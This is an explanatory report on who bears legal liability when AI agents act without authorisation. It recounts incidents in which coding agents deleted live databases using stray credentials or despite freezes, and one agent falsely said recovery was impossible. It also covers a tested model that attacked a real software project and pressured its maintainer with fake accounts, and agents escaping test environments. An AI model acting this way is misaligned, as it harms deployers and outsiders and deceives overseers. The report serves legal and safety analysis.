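# Who is responsible when an AI agent acts without authorisation: the deployer, the vendor or the user

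## Who is involved when an AI agent acts without permission?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan steps and act through tools to reach a goal someone has set. Firms use agents to write code, answer customers and handle routine requests, and individuals use them to book restaurants and manage their calendars. Unlike a chatbot, which only produces text that a person may or may not act on, an agent can send an email, pay an invoice or delete a file before anyone has checked the action.

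An AI agent that acts without permission may cause a loss of money or data, but it has no assets to pay for the damage. The law firm Freshfields explains that English law starts from the premise that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot themselves be liable. Responsibility therefore has to fall on people and companies, and there are usually several candidates: the company that trained the model, another that turned it into a product, a third that deployed the product, and the employee of that third company who typed the request.

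### From a goal to a series of acts

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the parts of an AI agent. The model interprets the request and plans how to carry it out. Instructions in ordinary language set the agent's role and limits, and a memory stores information from earlier exchanges. Tools connect the agent to other software, so that it can write to a database or make a payment. Controls restrict what it may read, use or change. Engineers often call the layer around the model the harness. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines the harness as the software and settings through which a model receives context, uses tools and produces effects outside itself. This distinction is useful in arguments about liability because the company that builds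 the harness may not be the one that trained the model.

An AI agent pursues a goal in a loop, planning steps, acting on them and revising the plan when something goes wrong. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Claude developer Anthropic, illustrates this with an expense claim. A user asks the agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent plans the steps (read each photo, extract the amount, choose a category, file the claim) and begins. The company's system then flags a hotel bill as over the nightly limit. The agent doesn't know the limit, so it may ask whether to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive. If the user agrees, it reads the policy, revises the plan and tries again. The agent chose nearly every step after the user's one-sentence request. A less careful agent might have split the hotel bill in two to get around the limit, without telling the user.

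No programmer wrote those intermediate steps in advance. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) compares traditional software to a vending machine, in which the coin and the button determine the result. A spam filter that learns from examples, by contrast, develops its own rules for sorting new mail. Autonomy in this sense means only that developers and deployers have not completely determined the system's behaviour beforehand, not that the system has a will.

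How much damage an agent can do depends on its action-space (what its tools and permissions let it do) and on how freely it chooses its own steps. IMDA describes four degrees of human involvement: a person approves every action, approves only significant ones, approves only critical ones such as deleting a database, or just observes and perhaps audits the record afterwards. "Computer use" agents have the widest action-space. They click, scroll and type as a person would, so they don't need a specially built connection to each program.

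Permissions and instructions are easily confused, and much of the later argument depends on the difference between them. A permission is a technical setting, so if the agent's login allows reading but not deleting, an attempt to delete fails. An instruction is text the model receives along with its other input, and the model may not follow it. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA recommends enforcing human approval through the system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a safeguard that exists only in its prompt.

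### Four kinds of unauthorised action

IMDA defines unauthorised actions as those outside an agent's permitted scope or authority, such as going ahead without an approval that company policy requires. That is the view from inside the firm. An act can also be unauthorised because the owner of the affected system never allowed it, whatever the agent's own user would have said. Putting the two together gives four kinds:

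- An agent acts against an express instruction. In a hypothetical case from IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a user called Alice tells her assistant to ask before any high-impact action, and it breaks into a cloud provider's servers without asking.
- An agent goes beyond the permissions it has. The same paper recounts a real incident in which a coding agent needed the head of engineering to approve a bug fix, could not reach him because he was off work in another time zone, and found a way to push the fix into the live product anyway.
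- An agent stays within its technical permissions but does what no one intended. An agent that begins diverting a company's graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency, another of IMDA's examples, belongs here if it already had free use of those processors.
- An agent acts against the will of the owner of another system. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world*, a law firm's commentary, cites OpenAI's reported disclosure in July 2026 that an agent had escaped a test environment and intruded into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models, without direct human instruction.

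An unauthorised act can be of more than one kind, as when Alice's assistant disobeys her and also trespasses on someone else's servers. Classifying the act is still useful because each kind requires different evidence. If the agent broke an instruction, investigators read the prompt and examine how the model was disposed to treat it. If it breached its permissions, they ask who built the barrier and why it failed. If it stayed within its permissions, they ask who made them so broad. If it entered an outsider's system, no agreement between the user and the vendor can supply the outsider's consent.

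### Who controls what

IMDA's discussion paper of May 2026 gives the most detailed public account of the parties involved. It came from a working group of more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community, including academics, private practitioners, officials and staff of OpenAI, Google and Meta. It is not binding on courts and makes no specific policy recommendations. The paper names seven actors, and the last column of the table below gives the plainer terms for them.

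| Actor in IMDA's paper | What it controls | What it does not control | Plainer term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training process and data, safety evaluations, the model's guardrails, limits on use | How others fine-tune, prompt and use the model | Model developer |
| Tooling provider | The tool's code, security, access controls and rate limits | When the agent calls the tool, and in what context | A supplier to the vendor |
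| Platform provider | Terms of use, platform security, the models and applications it hosts | The form and use of the finished agent | A supplier, or the vendor if it sells the agent |
| System provider | System prompts, selection of tools, sequence of tasks, features for approval and monitoring | How the deployer uses the agent, and the quality of the deployer's data | Vendor |
| Deployer | The use case, access to company data, rights to read, write or delete, oversight procedures | Flaws in the system's design, outages of outside tools | Deployer, or operator |
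| End user | The goal, the context, limits stated in the prompt, approvals at set points | Flaws in the system's design, outages of outside tools | User |
| Third party | Very little beyond its own systems | Every decision higher up the chain | Third party |

The vendor is the company that sells the agent, whether or not it trained the underlying model. The deployer is the firm that puts the agent to work for its own purposes, and the user is the person who gives it a goal. In an office, the employer is the deployer and the employee is the user. A consumer who subscribes to a personal assistant is also a user. IMDA's group considered treating Alice as a deployer because she set goals and constraints for her assistant, but on balance kept her as a user. That fits the EU's AI Act, which excludes personal, non-professional activity from its definition of a deployer.

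One company can fill several of these roles, and other sources divide them differently. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, sets out how English law treats AI harm that nobody caused deliberately. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body, published this statement in July 2026. According to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, a summary by Whittaker, a member of the taskforce's expert group, the statement adds data providers and hosting suppliers to the list and does not separate deployers from users. That separation is worth keeping for agents, because the person who types a request often has no say over which databases the agent can reach.

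The model developer has the most influence over an agent's basic behaviour but, as IMDA points out, knows the least about where the agent will be used. The deployer knows what the agent will be used for, such as payroll, but cannot retrain the model. The developer can also cut off a customer if it serves the model over the internet, but not if it has released the model for download.

Alice's case shows how many of these parties a single act can involve. Company Y sells her the assistant, which runs on another company's model and works a browser through a third company's tool. She gives it access to a document with her card details, hosted by cloud provider Z, and asks it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance, so the assistant hacks into Z's servers to get the document, despite Z's industry-standard security. The hack prolongs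 the outage and exposes the files of other customers, some of whom become victims of identity theft. Alice had told the assistant to ask her first, but its written reasoning shows that it classed the hack as a high-impact action, judged that she was asleep, and went ahead because the class might fill up.

### The basic legal concepts

A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce. Companies in the chain use contracts to set out what an agent should do and who bears which loss, and Whittaker reports that in English law contract will generally be the primary basis for dividing liability among them. The main limit is privity, the rule that a contract ordinarily gives rights and duties only to those who made it. Company Y's terms of use make Alice responsible for whatever the assistant does. Z never agreed to those terms, so they cannot by themselves take away any claim Z has against Y.

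Where there is no contract, the main route is negligence, which is liability for harm through carelessness. It belongs to the law of tort, the body of rules on civil wrongs other than breach of contract. A claimant has to establish four things:

1. Duty: the defendant owed this claimant a duty to take care. Courts look at whether harm was foreseeable and at how close the relationship was.
2. Breach: the defendant fell below the standard of care, meaning the precautions that a reasonable person or firm in the same position would have taken.
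3. Causation: the breach led to the loss. The usual test asks whether the loss would have happened without it.
4. Recoverable damage: the loss is of a kind that a reasonable person could have foreseen, and the claimant can prove its amount.

A claim fails unless all of these are established. For instance, Z might show that Company Y tested its assistant badly and still lose if a court held that Y owed no duty to a cloud provider it had never dealt with.

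Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, though the claimant must still show that the defendant's product or activity caused the harm. The classic common-law case is *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a burst reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine. Some members of IMDA's group thought the escaping water was a helpful analogy for an agent that behaves unexpectedly. Courts have generally limited the rule to "dangerous things", however, and other members were wary of describing agents that way.

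Product liability is a form of strict liability for defective products, and whether it covers an AI agent depends heavily on the country. The European Union adopted a new directive in 2024 that expressly counts software as a product. It covers only damage to natural persons, so a company that loses its database cannot claim under it. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and a late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing it into national law. In the United Kingdom, Whittaker explains, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 currently applies only where the AI is part of a physical product such as a robot, although the Law Commission intends to review the point. Singapore's product rules are narrow and do not cover losses from AI. On American law,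 Herbosch argues that AI agents are similar enough to traditional products that tort law needs to be refined rather than replaced.

Vicarious liability makes one person answer for another's wrong, as an employer does for an employee, even if the employer did nothing wrong. On Whittaker's account, English law does not extend this to an AI agent that does an employee's job, because another legal person must have committed the wrong and an AI system is not a legal person. An employer can still be vicariously liable for a human employee who misuses an AI tool. An AI agent is also not an agent in the legal sense, because a legal agent is a person with authority to act for someone else, the principal. IMDA's group briefly explored whether agency rules could nonetheless tie an AI agent's acts to the deployer that authorised them, then chose to concentrate on contract and tort.

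### Three disputes that look like one

People who ask who is responsible for an agent's act may have any of three lawsuits in mind.

A third party can sue anyone in the chain, so Z and the customers whose files leaked might pursue Alice, Company Y, the model developer or all of them. They have no contract with the model developer, and Z's contract with Alice concerns storage and may not cover what the agent did. Their claims would therefore rest mainly on tort law, including product liability where it applies. These claimants also know the least about what happened inside the agent, which makes breach and causation expensive to prove.

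A deployer can sue its vendor over harm to its own business, or to recover money it has already paid a third party. The deployer may be the only victim, as when a coding agent deleted the production database of the company PocketOS in 2026. In both situations, the deployer and vendor have a contract, and a court will begin by reading it.

A user can sue the deployer or the vendor. Alice might want Company Y to cover what she owes Z, and a shopper might want a retailer to undo an order that the retailer's agent placed wrongly. These are also contract disputes, but the user had no chance to negotiate the terms. IMDA's group worried that every company in the chain would disclaim responsibility, leaving the user with all the risk. Some laws limit such disclaimers, including Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977.

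One incident can lead to all three disputes, and their outcomes may differ. A court could order Company Y to compensate Z and then let Y recover part of the sum from the model developer. It could also hold Alice liable to Z and find that Y's terms leave her without recourse. The adopted EU directive also separates victims' claims from claims between companies. A manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product may agree not to recover losses from that firm, but the agreement cannot reduce what an injured person may claim from either company.

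## What has gone wrong so far, and who could have prevented it?

The best-documented unauthorised actions by AI agents happened during software work. In three of the four incidents below, a coding agent deleted live data or a running system that nobody had asked it to delete. In the fourth, a model that a British government institute was testing attacked a real software project. Several parties could have prevented each incident, and those that have publicly explained the cause have often disagreed.

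A party is not liable in negligence merely because it could have prevented a loss. But judging whether a firm took reasonable precautions requires knowing which ones were available to it.

### PocketOS: a token in the wrong file

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026 it was using a coding agent in its staging environment, a separate copy of the software where developers test changes before customers see them. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS was therefore the deployer, the company behind Cursor was the vendor, and Anthropic was the model developer. Railway, the cloud provider that stored PocketOS's data, had no part in building the agent.

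The fullest account of the deletion comes from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post on X the next day. The agent ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with a login, and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of storage. To do that it needed an API token, a string of characters that software uses to prove it may act on another service, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single request, and Railway's system deleted the production database, the live one with the customers' data, in nine seconds.

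The backups that PocketOS could see disappeared with the volume, and its most recent recoverable copy was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway recovered the data. In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, for ABC News, Leib (2026) quotes Crane as saying on the Sunday that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had restored it within 30 minutes of finding out. Cooper confirmed this, counting the 30 minutes from when Railway connected with Crane. Before the recovery, Crane had complained in the original post, which drew more than 6.8 million views, that after 30 hours Railway still could not say whether recovery was possible. Both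 timings may be right, because a problem can take a day to reach the person in a company who can solve it. Any claim for compensation would now mostly concern a weekend of disruption and repair work rather than the permanent loss of a database.

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. Cursor, in his view, advertised guardrails against destructive commands but relied on written rules that the model could break. Railway let a single request delete a volume without confirmation, kept backups in the same volume as the original data, and issued tokens with unlimited permissions. He left the question of Anthropic's responsibility for a later post.

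Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab acknowledged in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, while deletions through the API (the interface that other software uses) took effect at once. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API. Abdelwahab also reported that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, and that the deletion had only made PocketOS's backups look unavailable.

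The two accounts conflict on tokens. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a token's powers. Abdelwahab replied that customers could limit one to a workspace, a project or a single environment, and that PocketOS's token had the widest access possible. But he also admitted that the process for creating a token made the widest option the easiest to pick. A narrower token might not have saved the database. If the domains belonged to PocketOS's live service, even a token restricted to that environment might have been able to delete the live volume. Crane needed a token limited by type of operation, one that could only change domains.

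Railway staff already knew about the missing delay. On 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS lost its database, another customer deleted the wrong volume through the same API while trying to fix a fault. The customer asked for help in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), and a Railway employee answered that API deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website. It helps Railway that the employee could point to documentation that gave the same warning. But Railway can hardly call the PocketOS loss unforeseeable when another customer had just lost live data the same way. That customer described the mistake as their own and did not mention an AI agent.

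Cursor's role is harder to reconstruct. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment but printed no answer from either. According to Cursor's *Agent Security* documentation as of May 2026, an agent may by default read files freely, but a person must approve each terminal command (a typed instruction to the computer). The deletion request that Crane reproduced is a terminal command, so under those defaults somebody should have seen an approval prompt before it ran. PocketOS may have switched approvals off or pre-approved this type of command, someone may have clicked through the prompt, or the safeguard may have failed. It is unclear from Crane's post which of these happened. The answer would matter a great deal in court, because a failed safeguard points towards Cursor and the other explanations point towards PocketOS.

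Cursor's own warnings also make it harder to assign responsibility. In its documentation, Cursor calls the pre-approval list "best-effort" and advises users never to select "Run Everything", though the product offers that mode. In *Critical incident*, a thread on Cursor's forum about a different loss, an apparent staff member called destructive commands outside the project folder "a known issue". They explained that the protection for outside files covered only the agent's editing tools and did not stop deletion commands typed into the terminal. A later setting has a second model review the agent's actions, but Cursor warns that this is "not a security boundary" either.

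Many readers took the agent's "confession" as the most striking evidence. Asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent listed the rules it had broken and admitted that it had guessed. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and from the conversation so far, and that agents tend to produce what will satisfy the user. The confession is therefore poor evidence of why the agent acted. It is better evidence of the instructions in force, since Crane says the quoted rules match Cursor's documented prompt and PocketOS's own project rules. However, the rule that the agent quoted at length prohibits destructive *git* commands, which alter a project's code history. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so a lawyer for the vendor could argue that the agent did not break that rule.

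PocketOS could have kept the token out of files the agent could read, turned on approvals if they were off, and stored a recent backup with another provider. Cursor could have blocked deletion commands in its software instead of relying on instructions to the model. Anthropic could perhaps have trained the model to report the login problem and wait. But Railway's 48-hour delay would have been the most dependable precaution, because it works even when the agent ignores its rules and nobody is watching.

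### Replit: a freeze that did not freeze anything

A similar loss had occurred nine months earlier on a platform where one company, Replit, supplied nearly everything, including the coding agent and the hosting for whatever it built. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out the agent and posting about the experience. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. This happened during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems, and despite instructions not to proceed without human approval.

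The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data himself. He told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent when it said it had deleted the database. A less persistent user might have believed the agent and rebuilt the records from scratch, so a false report can add to the loss caused by the deletion.

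Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on X that the agent, while working in development, had deleted data from the production database. He called this "unacceptable" and did not blame the customer. The company announced an automatic separation of development and production databases and improvements to rollback. It was also working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without putting live code at risk.

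If the original product had separated the databases by default, an agent working in development could not have reached the live records. If the freeze had been a technical lock, the agent's deletion would have failed. But the freeze seems to have been only an instruction from Lemkin, which the system did not enforce.

Replit was much better placed than Lemkin to prevent the deletion. Lemkin was both deployer and user, and the main precaution open to him was to experiment on copied or invented records. That would have been sensible, but Replit marketed its service to people who describe what they want in ordinary language, and they may not know that development and production should be separate. Replit's later repair proves that it could have taken the precaution earlier, but not that a court would have required it to. Masad's apology was a statement to customers rather than an admission of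 legal liability.

The facts of the Replit case are less disputed than those of the PocketOS case because the vendor confirmed the central event. The agent wrote that it had panicked when database queries returned nothing, but this does not establish what happened inside the model, for the same reasons that apply to the PocketOS confession.

### Kiro: "user error" at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells the coding agent Kiro and uses it internally. *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, published by the Financial Times in February 2026, reported that Kiro had interrupted an AWS system for 13 hours in mid-December 2025. Four unnamed sources told the newspaper that engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment".

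Amazon confirmed the interruption but disputed its reported scale and cause. A spokesperson told Reuters on 20 February that the event had affected one cost-management feature, not AWS generally. Amazon identified the feature as AWS Cost Explorer and called the event "extremely limited". According to GeekWire, Amazon attributed the disruption to a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), said the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual work, and said it had received no customer inquiries. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes Amazon as calling the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence".

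The reports agree that Kiro had too much access. According to Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, two people normally have to sign off before Kiro can push a change. Here the agent had its operator's permissions, which human error had made broader than expected. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes a Financial Times source who said the engineers had let the agent resolve the issue "without intervention" and called the outages "entirely foreseeable". This is an unnamed employee's opinion after the fact, so it is weak evidence of what Amazon should have expected.

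On the reported facts, the Cost Explorer outage required both a role that allowed Kiro to delete the environment and a decision by Kiro to delete it, so "user error" and "AI error" are not real alternatives. Amazon's explanation covers how the agent was able to act, but not why it treated deletion as a reasonable repair or whether an engineer with the same excessive access would have done the same. Amazon is right that people also misuse excessive permissions, as the Railway customer's mistake on 13 April shows.

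The choice of label has little financial effect within Amazon, which is the vendor, the deployer and the users' employer, but it would matter a great deal to an outside customer. If Kiro deleted a bank's systems while using a role with too many permissions, "user error" would put the loss on the bank, while "AI error" would suggest that Amazon was responsible. A vendor therefore has a commercial interest in how people describe its own accidents with a tool it sells, although its description may still be accurate.

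As deployer, Amazon could have given Kiro its own role with narrower permissions and required a second person to review the change. It now lists mandatory peer review for production access among its safeguards. As vendor, it could have made the two-person approval apply regardless of the operator's permissions, so that an error in setting those permissions would not also remove the approval step.

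The number of incidents is also in dispute. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported that several employees had confirmed a second incident, involving another Amazon coding tool called Q Developer. Amazon calls the claim of a second event affecting AWS entirely false. Outsiders cannot check, because Amazon never published its internal review of the December event. After a separate report about outages on its shopping site, Amazon again said that AI was not the cause, but acknowledged that its systems had let an engineering team's error spread further than it should have, which fairly describes the Kiro incident too.

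### The UK AI Security Institute: a test that reached real people

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project. The model also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The institute had given the model internet access and run the test with the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. It says no harm resulted.

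The institute was both deployer and user, Anthropic was the vendor and model developer, and the maintainer was a third party who had not agreed to take part. Switching off safeguards can be legitimate when testing what a model can do. But it removes one barrier, so the tester needs a stronger one elsewhere, such as a closed network where the model can reach only imitation targets. The institute controlled that choice. Anthropic had more influence over how readily the model would attack an outsider.

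*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that when the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real and unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when researchers asked the model separately about such an attack, it often answered that the attack would be harmful. This suggests that a deployer needs more protection than a sentence in the prompt saying that outsiders are real. The result comes from one scenario with safeguards off, so it does not show how often products in ordinary use would attack.

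Newer Claude models attacked less in the replay. They also said more often that they were being tested, so they may have attacked less partly because they recognised the test, not because they were more restrained. Anthropic's own review, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". By that account, the model behaved badly regardless of what the institute's settings allowed. Cases where a developer's own agents left its tests raise further questions, because the developer also chooses the settings.

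### The causes that recur

The table compares the incidents by four causes. "Unclear" means that the public accounts do not establish the point.

| Incident | Over-broad credentials | Test and live systems not separated | No effective approval step for an irreversible act | Agent worked around an obstacle instead of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Yes. A token for managing domains could delete storage | Yes. Work in staging reached the live database | Yes at Railway, whose API required no confirmation. Unclear at Cursor | Yes. After a login problem, the agent found and used an unrelated token |
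| Replit, July 2025 | Yes. The agent could delete live records during a freeze | Yes. Replit introduced automatic separation afterwards | Yes. Lemkin required approval, but the system did not enforce it | Unclear. Only the agent's own explanation mentions a difficulty |
| Kiro, December 2025 | Yes. A misconfigured role gave the agent too much access | Unclear | Yes. The usual sign-off by two people did not stop the deletion | Unclear. The agent chose deletion as a repair, but no report describes a barrier it evaded |
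| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Unclear. The known problem was open internet access | Yes. A test reached a real project | Unclear | Yes. The model used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer |

Excessive access and missing approval steps appear in all three commercial incidents, and neither is unique to AI. Engineers knew long before coding agents existed that a login should give only the access its task requires. This partly supports Amazon's argument, but agents make these old weaknesses more dangerous. A token forgotten in an unrelated file might sit there for years without any employee thinking to use it for another purpose, but the PocketOS agent found one and used it during a routine task. Abdelwahab makes a related point about Railway's customers: agents act faster than people, and what they do is less closely tied to what someone asked them to do.

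A rule that holds only one party responsible would fit these failures badly, because several parties share control over the causes. A deployer chooses which credentials to give an agent, but the cloud provider decides how narrowly the deployer can limit each one's permissions. Either the agent's vendor or the provider of the affected service can require approval before a deletion. Only the model developer can retrain a model that works around obstacles, though everyone else can limit the damage it can do. In the PocketOS case, a change by any one of several companies would probably have prevented the data loss.

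The four causes do not cover every incident either. A user's post on Cursor's forum, *Production Data Loss Incident Caused by Cursor Agent Shell Command*, describes a loss on 13 May 2026 that began with the one-word request "sync". By the user's account, the agent wrote a deletion command with its quotation marks in the wrong form, and the computer deleted far more than the agent had specified. If so, the agent made an ordinary programming mistake on a live server, with no obstacle to evade and no stray token involved.

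### How little the reports reveal about frequency

Nobody can calculate from these cases how often agents exceed their authority, because the reports do not include the number of tasks that agents completed without trouble. The reports also do not show whether agents delete live data more often than human engineers do on comparable work, which a court or an insurer might want to know.

The cases also reached the public by unusual routes. Crane and Lemkin were founders with an audience, and both had reason to complain because they had lost data through someone else's product. The Kiro outage stayed out of the press for about two months, until people inside Amazon spoke to a newspaper. A firm whose agent damages only its own systems has little reason to announce it, and a user who refuses a dangerous command at the approval prompt has no loss to report. Incident databases have the same selection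 bias. The AI Incident Database, for example, draws on press reports for its PocketOS entry.

New stories show that the problem has continued, but not whether it is growing. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported in September that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Many more agents were in use by then than when Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's database, so the number of accidents could have risen even if the rate per task had fallen.

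Even the vendor may not know what happened. According to a reply in another forum thread, *Cursor Deleted/wiped my whole hard drive*, commands run on the user's own machine and "aren't logged server-side", so without local logs or the chat history Cursor could not confirm that its agent had run a destructive command. An agent that wipes a disk can therefore destroy the evidence that it did so, and an owner who blames the vendor may have no way to prove it.

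## Can a company answer that the AI acted on its own?

Arguing that the AI acted on its own rarely helps a company in an ordinary civil claim. A Canadian tribunal has rejected a version of this argument, and California has barred it by statute. It is far more useful where the other side must prove intention or knowledge, as under American hacking law, because the company can truthfully say that none of its people decided to break in.

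### The chatbot and the bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the answer linked to a page on which the airline ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt booked flights in both directions for C$1,630.36 and applied on 17 November. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

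British Columbia's small-claims body, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, decided the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers reasoned that the chatbot was part of the website and that a company is responsible for everything on its website. He ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and the bereavement fares. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

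Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which requires carelessness, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. He did not make it liable for whatever the chatbot might write. Air Canada's defence was weak because it gave no information about the nature of the chatbot and relied on contract terms that it never produced. A defendant with test records and a clear warning on the screen would have a better case. The decision also concerns a statement that a customer relied on. An agent that deletes data or enters a stranger's server makes no statement, so the reasoning about websites does not carry over directly.

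### The defence that California barred

Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred defendants from asserting that an AI "autonomously caused the harm". According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, the section applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff, which covers the model developer, the vendor, the deployer and the user.

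The section covers AI agents, although its author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, had other harms in mind. In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), she cited cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide. But the definition of AI, quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments", which includes a coding agent that deletes a database.

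The section leaves a defendant every other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. If PocketOS sued Cursor in California over its deleted database, Cursor could not plead that the model chose deletion by itself. It could argue that the data would have survived if Railway had delayed the deletion (causation), that it had no reason to expect a stray token with power over storage (foreseeability), or that PocketOS had left the token where the agent could read it (the fault of others). According to the Senate floor analysis (California Legislature, 2025), late amendments, made on 2 September 2025, clarified the bill's effect on defences and evidence.

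The law therefore does less than its wording first suggests. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right. The law creates no new claim, so a plaintiff must still prove negligence, a defective product or some other wrong, and can lose if every defendant took reasonable care. It also applies only in civil actions.

The exception for foreseeability will probably cause the most argument. A company may argue that no reasonable company could have predicted what the model did, but not that the model acted on its own. Lawyers can often reword the barred defence as the permitted one, and judges will have to decide when the substance of the argument has changed too. One workable test would be whether the evidence concerns what the defendant should have expected, as test results, earlier incidents and industry practice do.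 Evidence that the model made its own choice is relevant only to the barred defence.

### Ferguson's tools and audit trails

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has reached a similar position without a new statute. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson objected to humanlike language about agents at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. He regards such language as an attempt to shield companies from liability for outcomes they caused. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," he said, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. He thought it was too early for new laws.

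When an agent follows orders, as in Ferguson's example, it is fairly easy to say who is responsible. It is harder when an agent acts against instructions, as Replit's did after Jason Lemkin told it not to proceed without approval. Ferguson's example also suggests that responsibility lies with whoever gave the order, usually the user or the deployer rather than the company that built the tool. That would be consistent with his 2024 dissent from the FTC's decision to penalise Rytr for offering an AI writing tool that customers could use to generate fake reviews. But he evidently does not consider developers exempt, since the FTC has opened an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that left their test environments.

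Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan argues that this creates a de facto federal standard, under which companies will need permanent logs of who authorised a task, which permissions the agent had and which limits the system enforced. This is a columnist's reading of a conference remark, and the remark itself creates no duty. Keeping such logs is still sound advice, because a company that wants to prove it forbade an act, or that somebody else approved it, needs a record made at the time, and the agent's later explanation is a poor substitute.

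### Why agency law fits badly

Agency law has long held businesses responsible for what people do on their behalf, so lawyers naturally turn to it for AI. In American law, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains, an agency relationship arises when a principal shows that it wants the agent to act for it and under its control, and the agent consents. Software cannot give legal consent. The commentary in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, describes a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. It says this remains true when the program malfunctions, even if neither the designer nor the user anticipated the malfunction.

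A court could still borrow the rules of agency by analogy and ask whether the company behind the AI authorised the act. It would have four doctrines to work with:

- Express authority comes from what the principal has told the agent it may do. For an AI agent, the evidence would be a command or a setting.
- Implied authority comes from the nature of the task or from past dealings. A manager who has let an assistant reorder printer paper every month without comment has probably authorised the next order.
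- Apparent authority depends on what an outsider reasonably believes because of the principal's own conduct. A retailer that puts a sales agent on its website may have to honour a discount that it had privately told the agent never to offer.
- Ratification is approval after the fact. A firm that learns that its agent bought 50 chairs without permission, and knowingly keeps them, has to pay for them.

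The first of these relies again on the difference between instructions and permissions. PocketOS's token could delete storage, but that does not mean PocketOS had authorised a deletion. A caretaker with keys to every flat has no authority to enter a flat the landlord has told them not to enter. By the same reasoning, a written instruction should limit an AI agent's authority even when the agent's login allows more.

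These doctrines suit orders, refunds and promises, but they do much less for the victim of a break-in. In IMDA's example, Alice had told her assistant to ask before high-impact actions, so it had no actual authority to hack the cloud provider Z. It had no apparent authority either, because Alice had never led Z to believe that the assistant could enter its servers. Even for purchases, Frankfurt Kurnit finds no settled answer on whether a consumer has received notice of a website's terms when only the consumer's AI agent has seen them.

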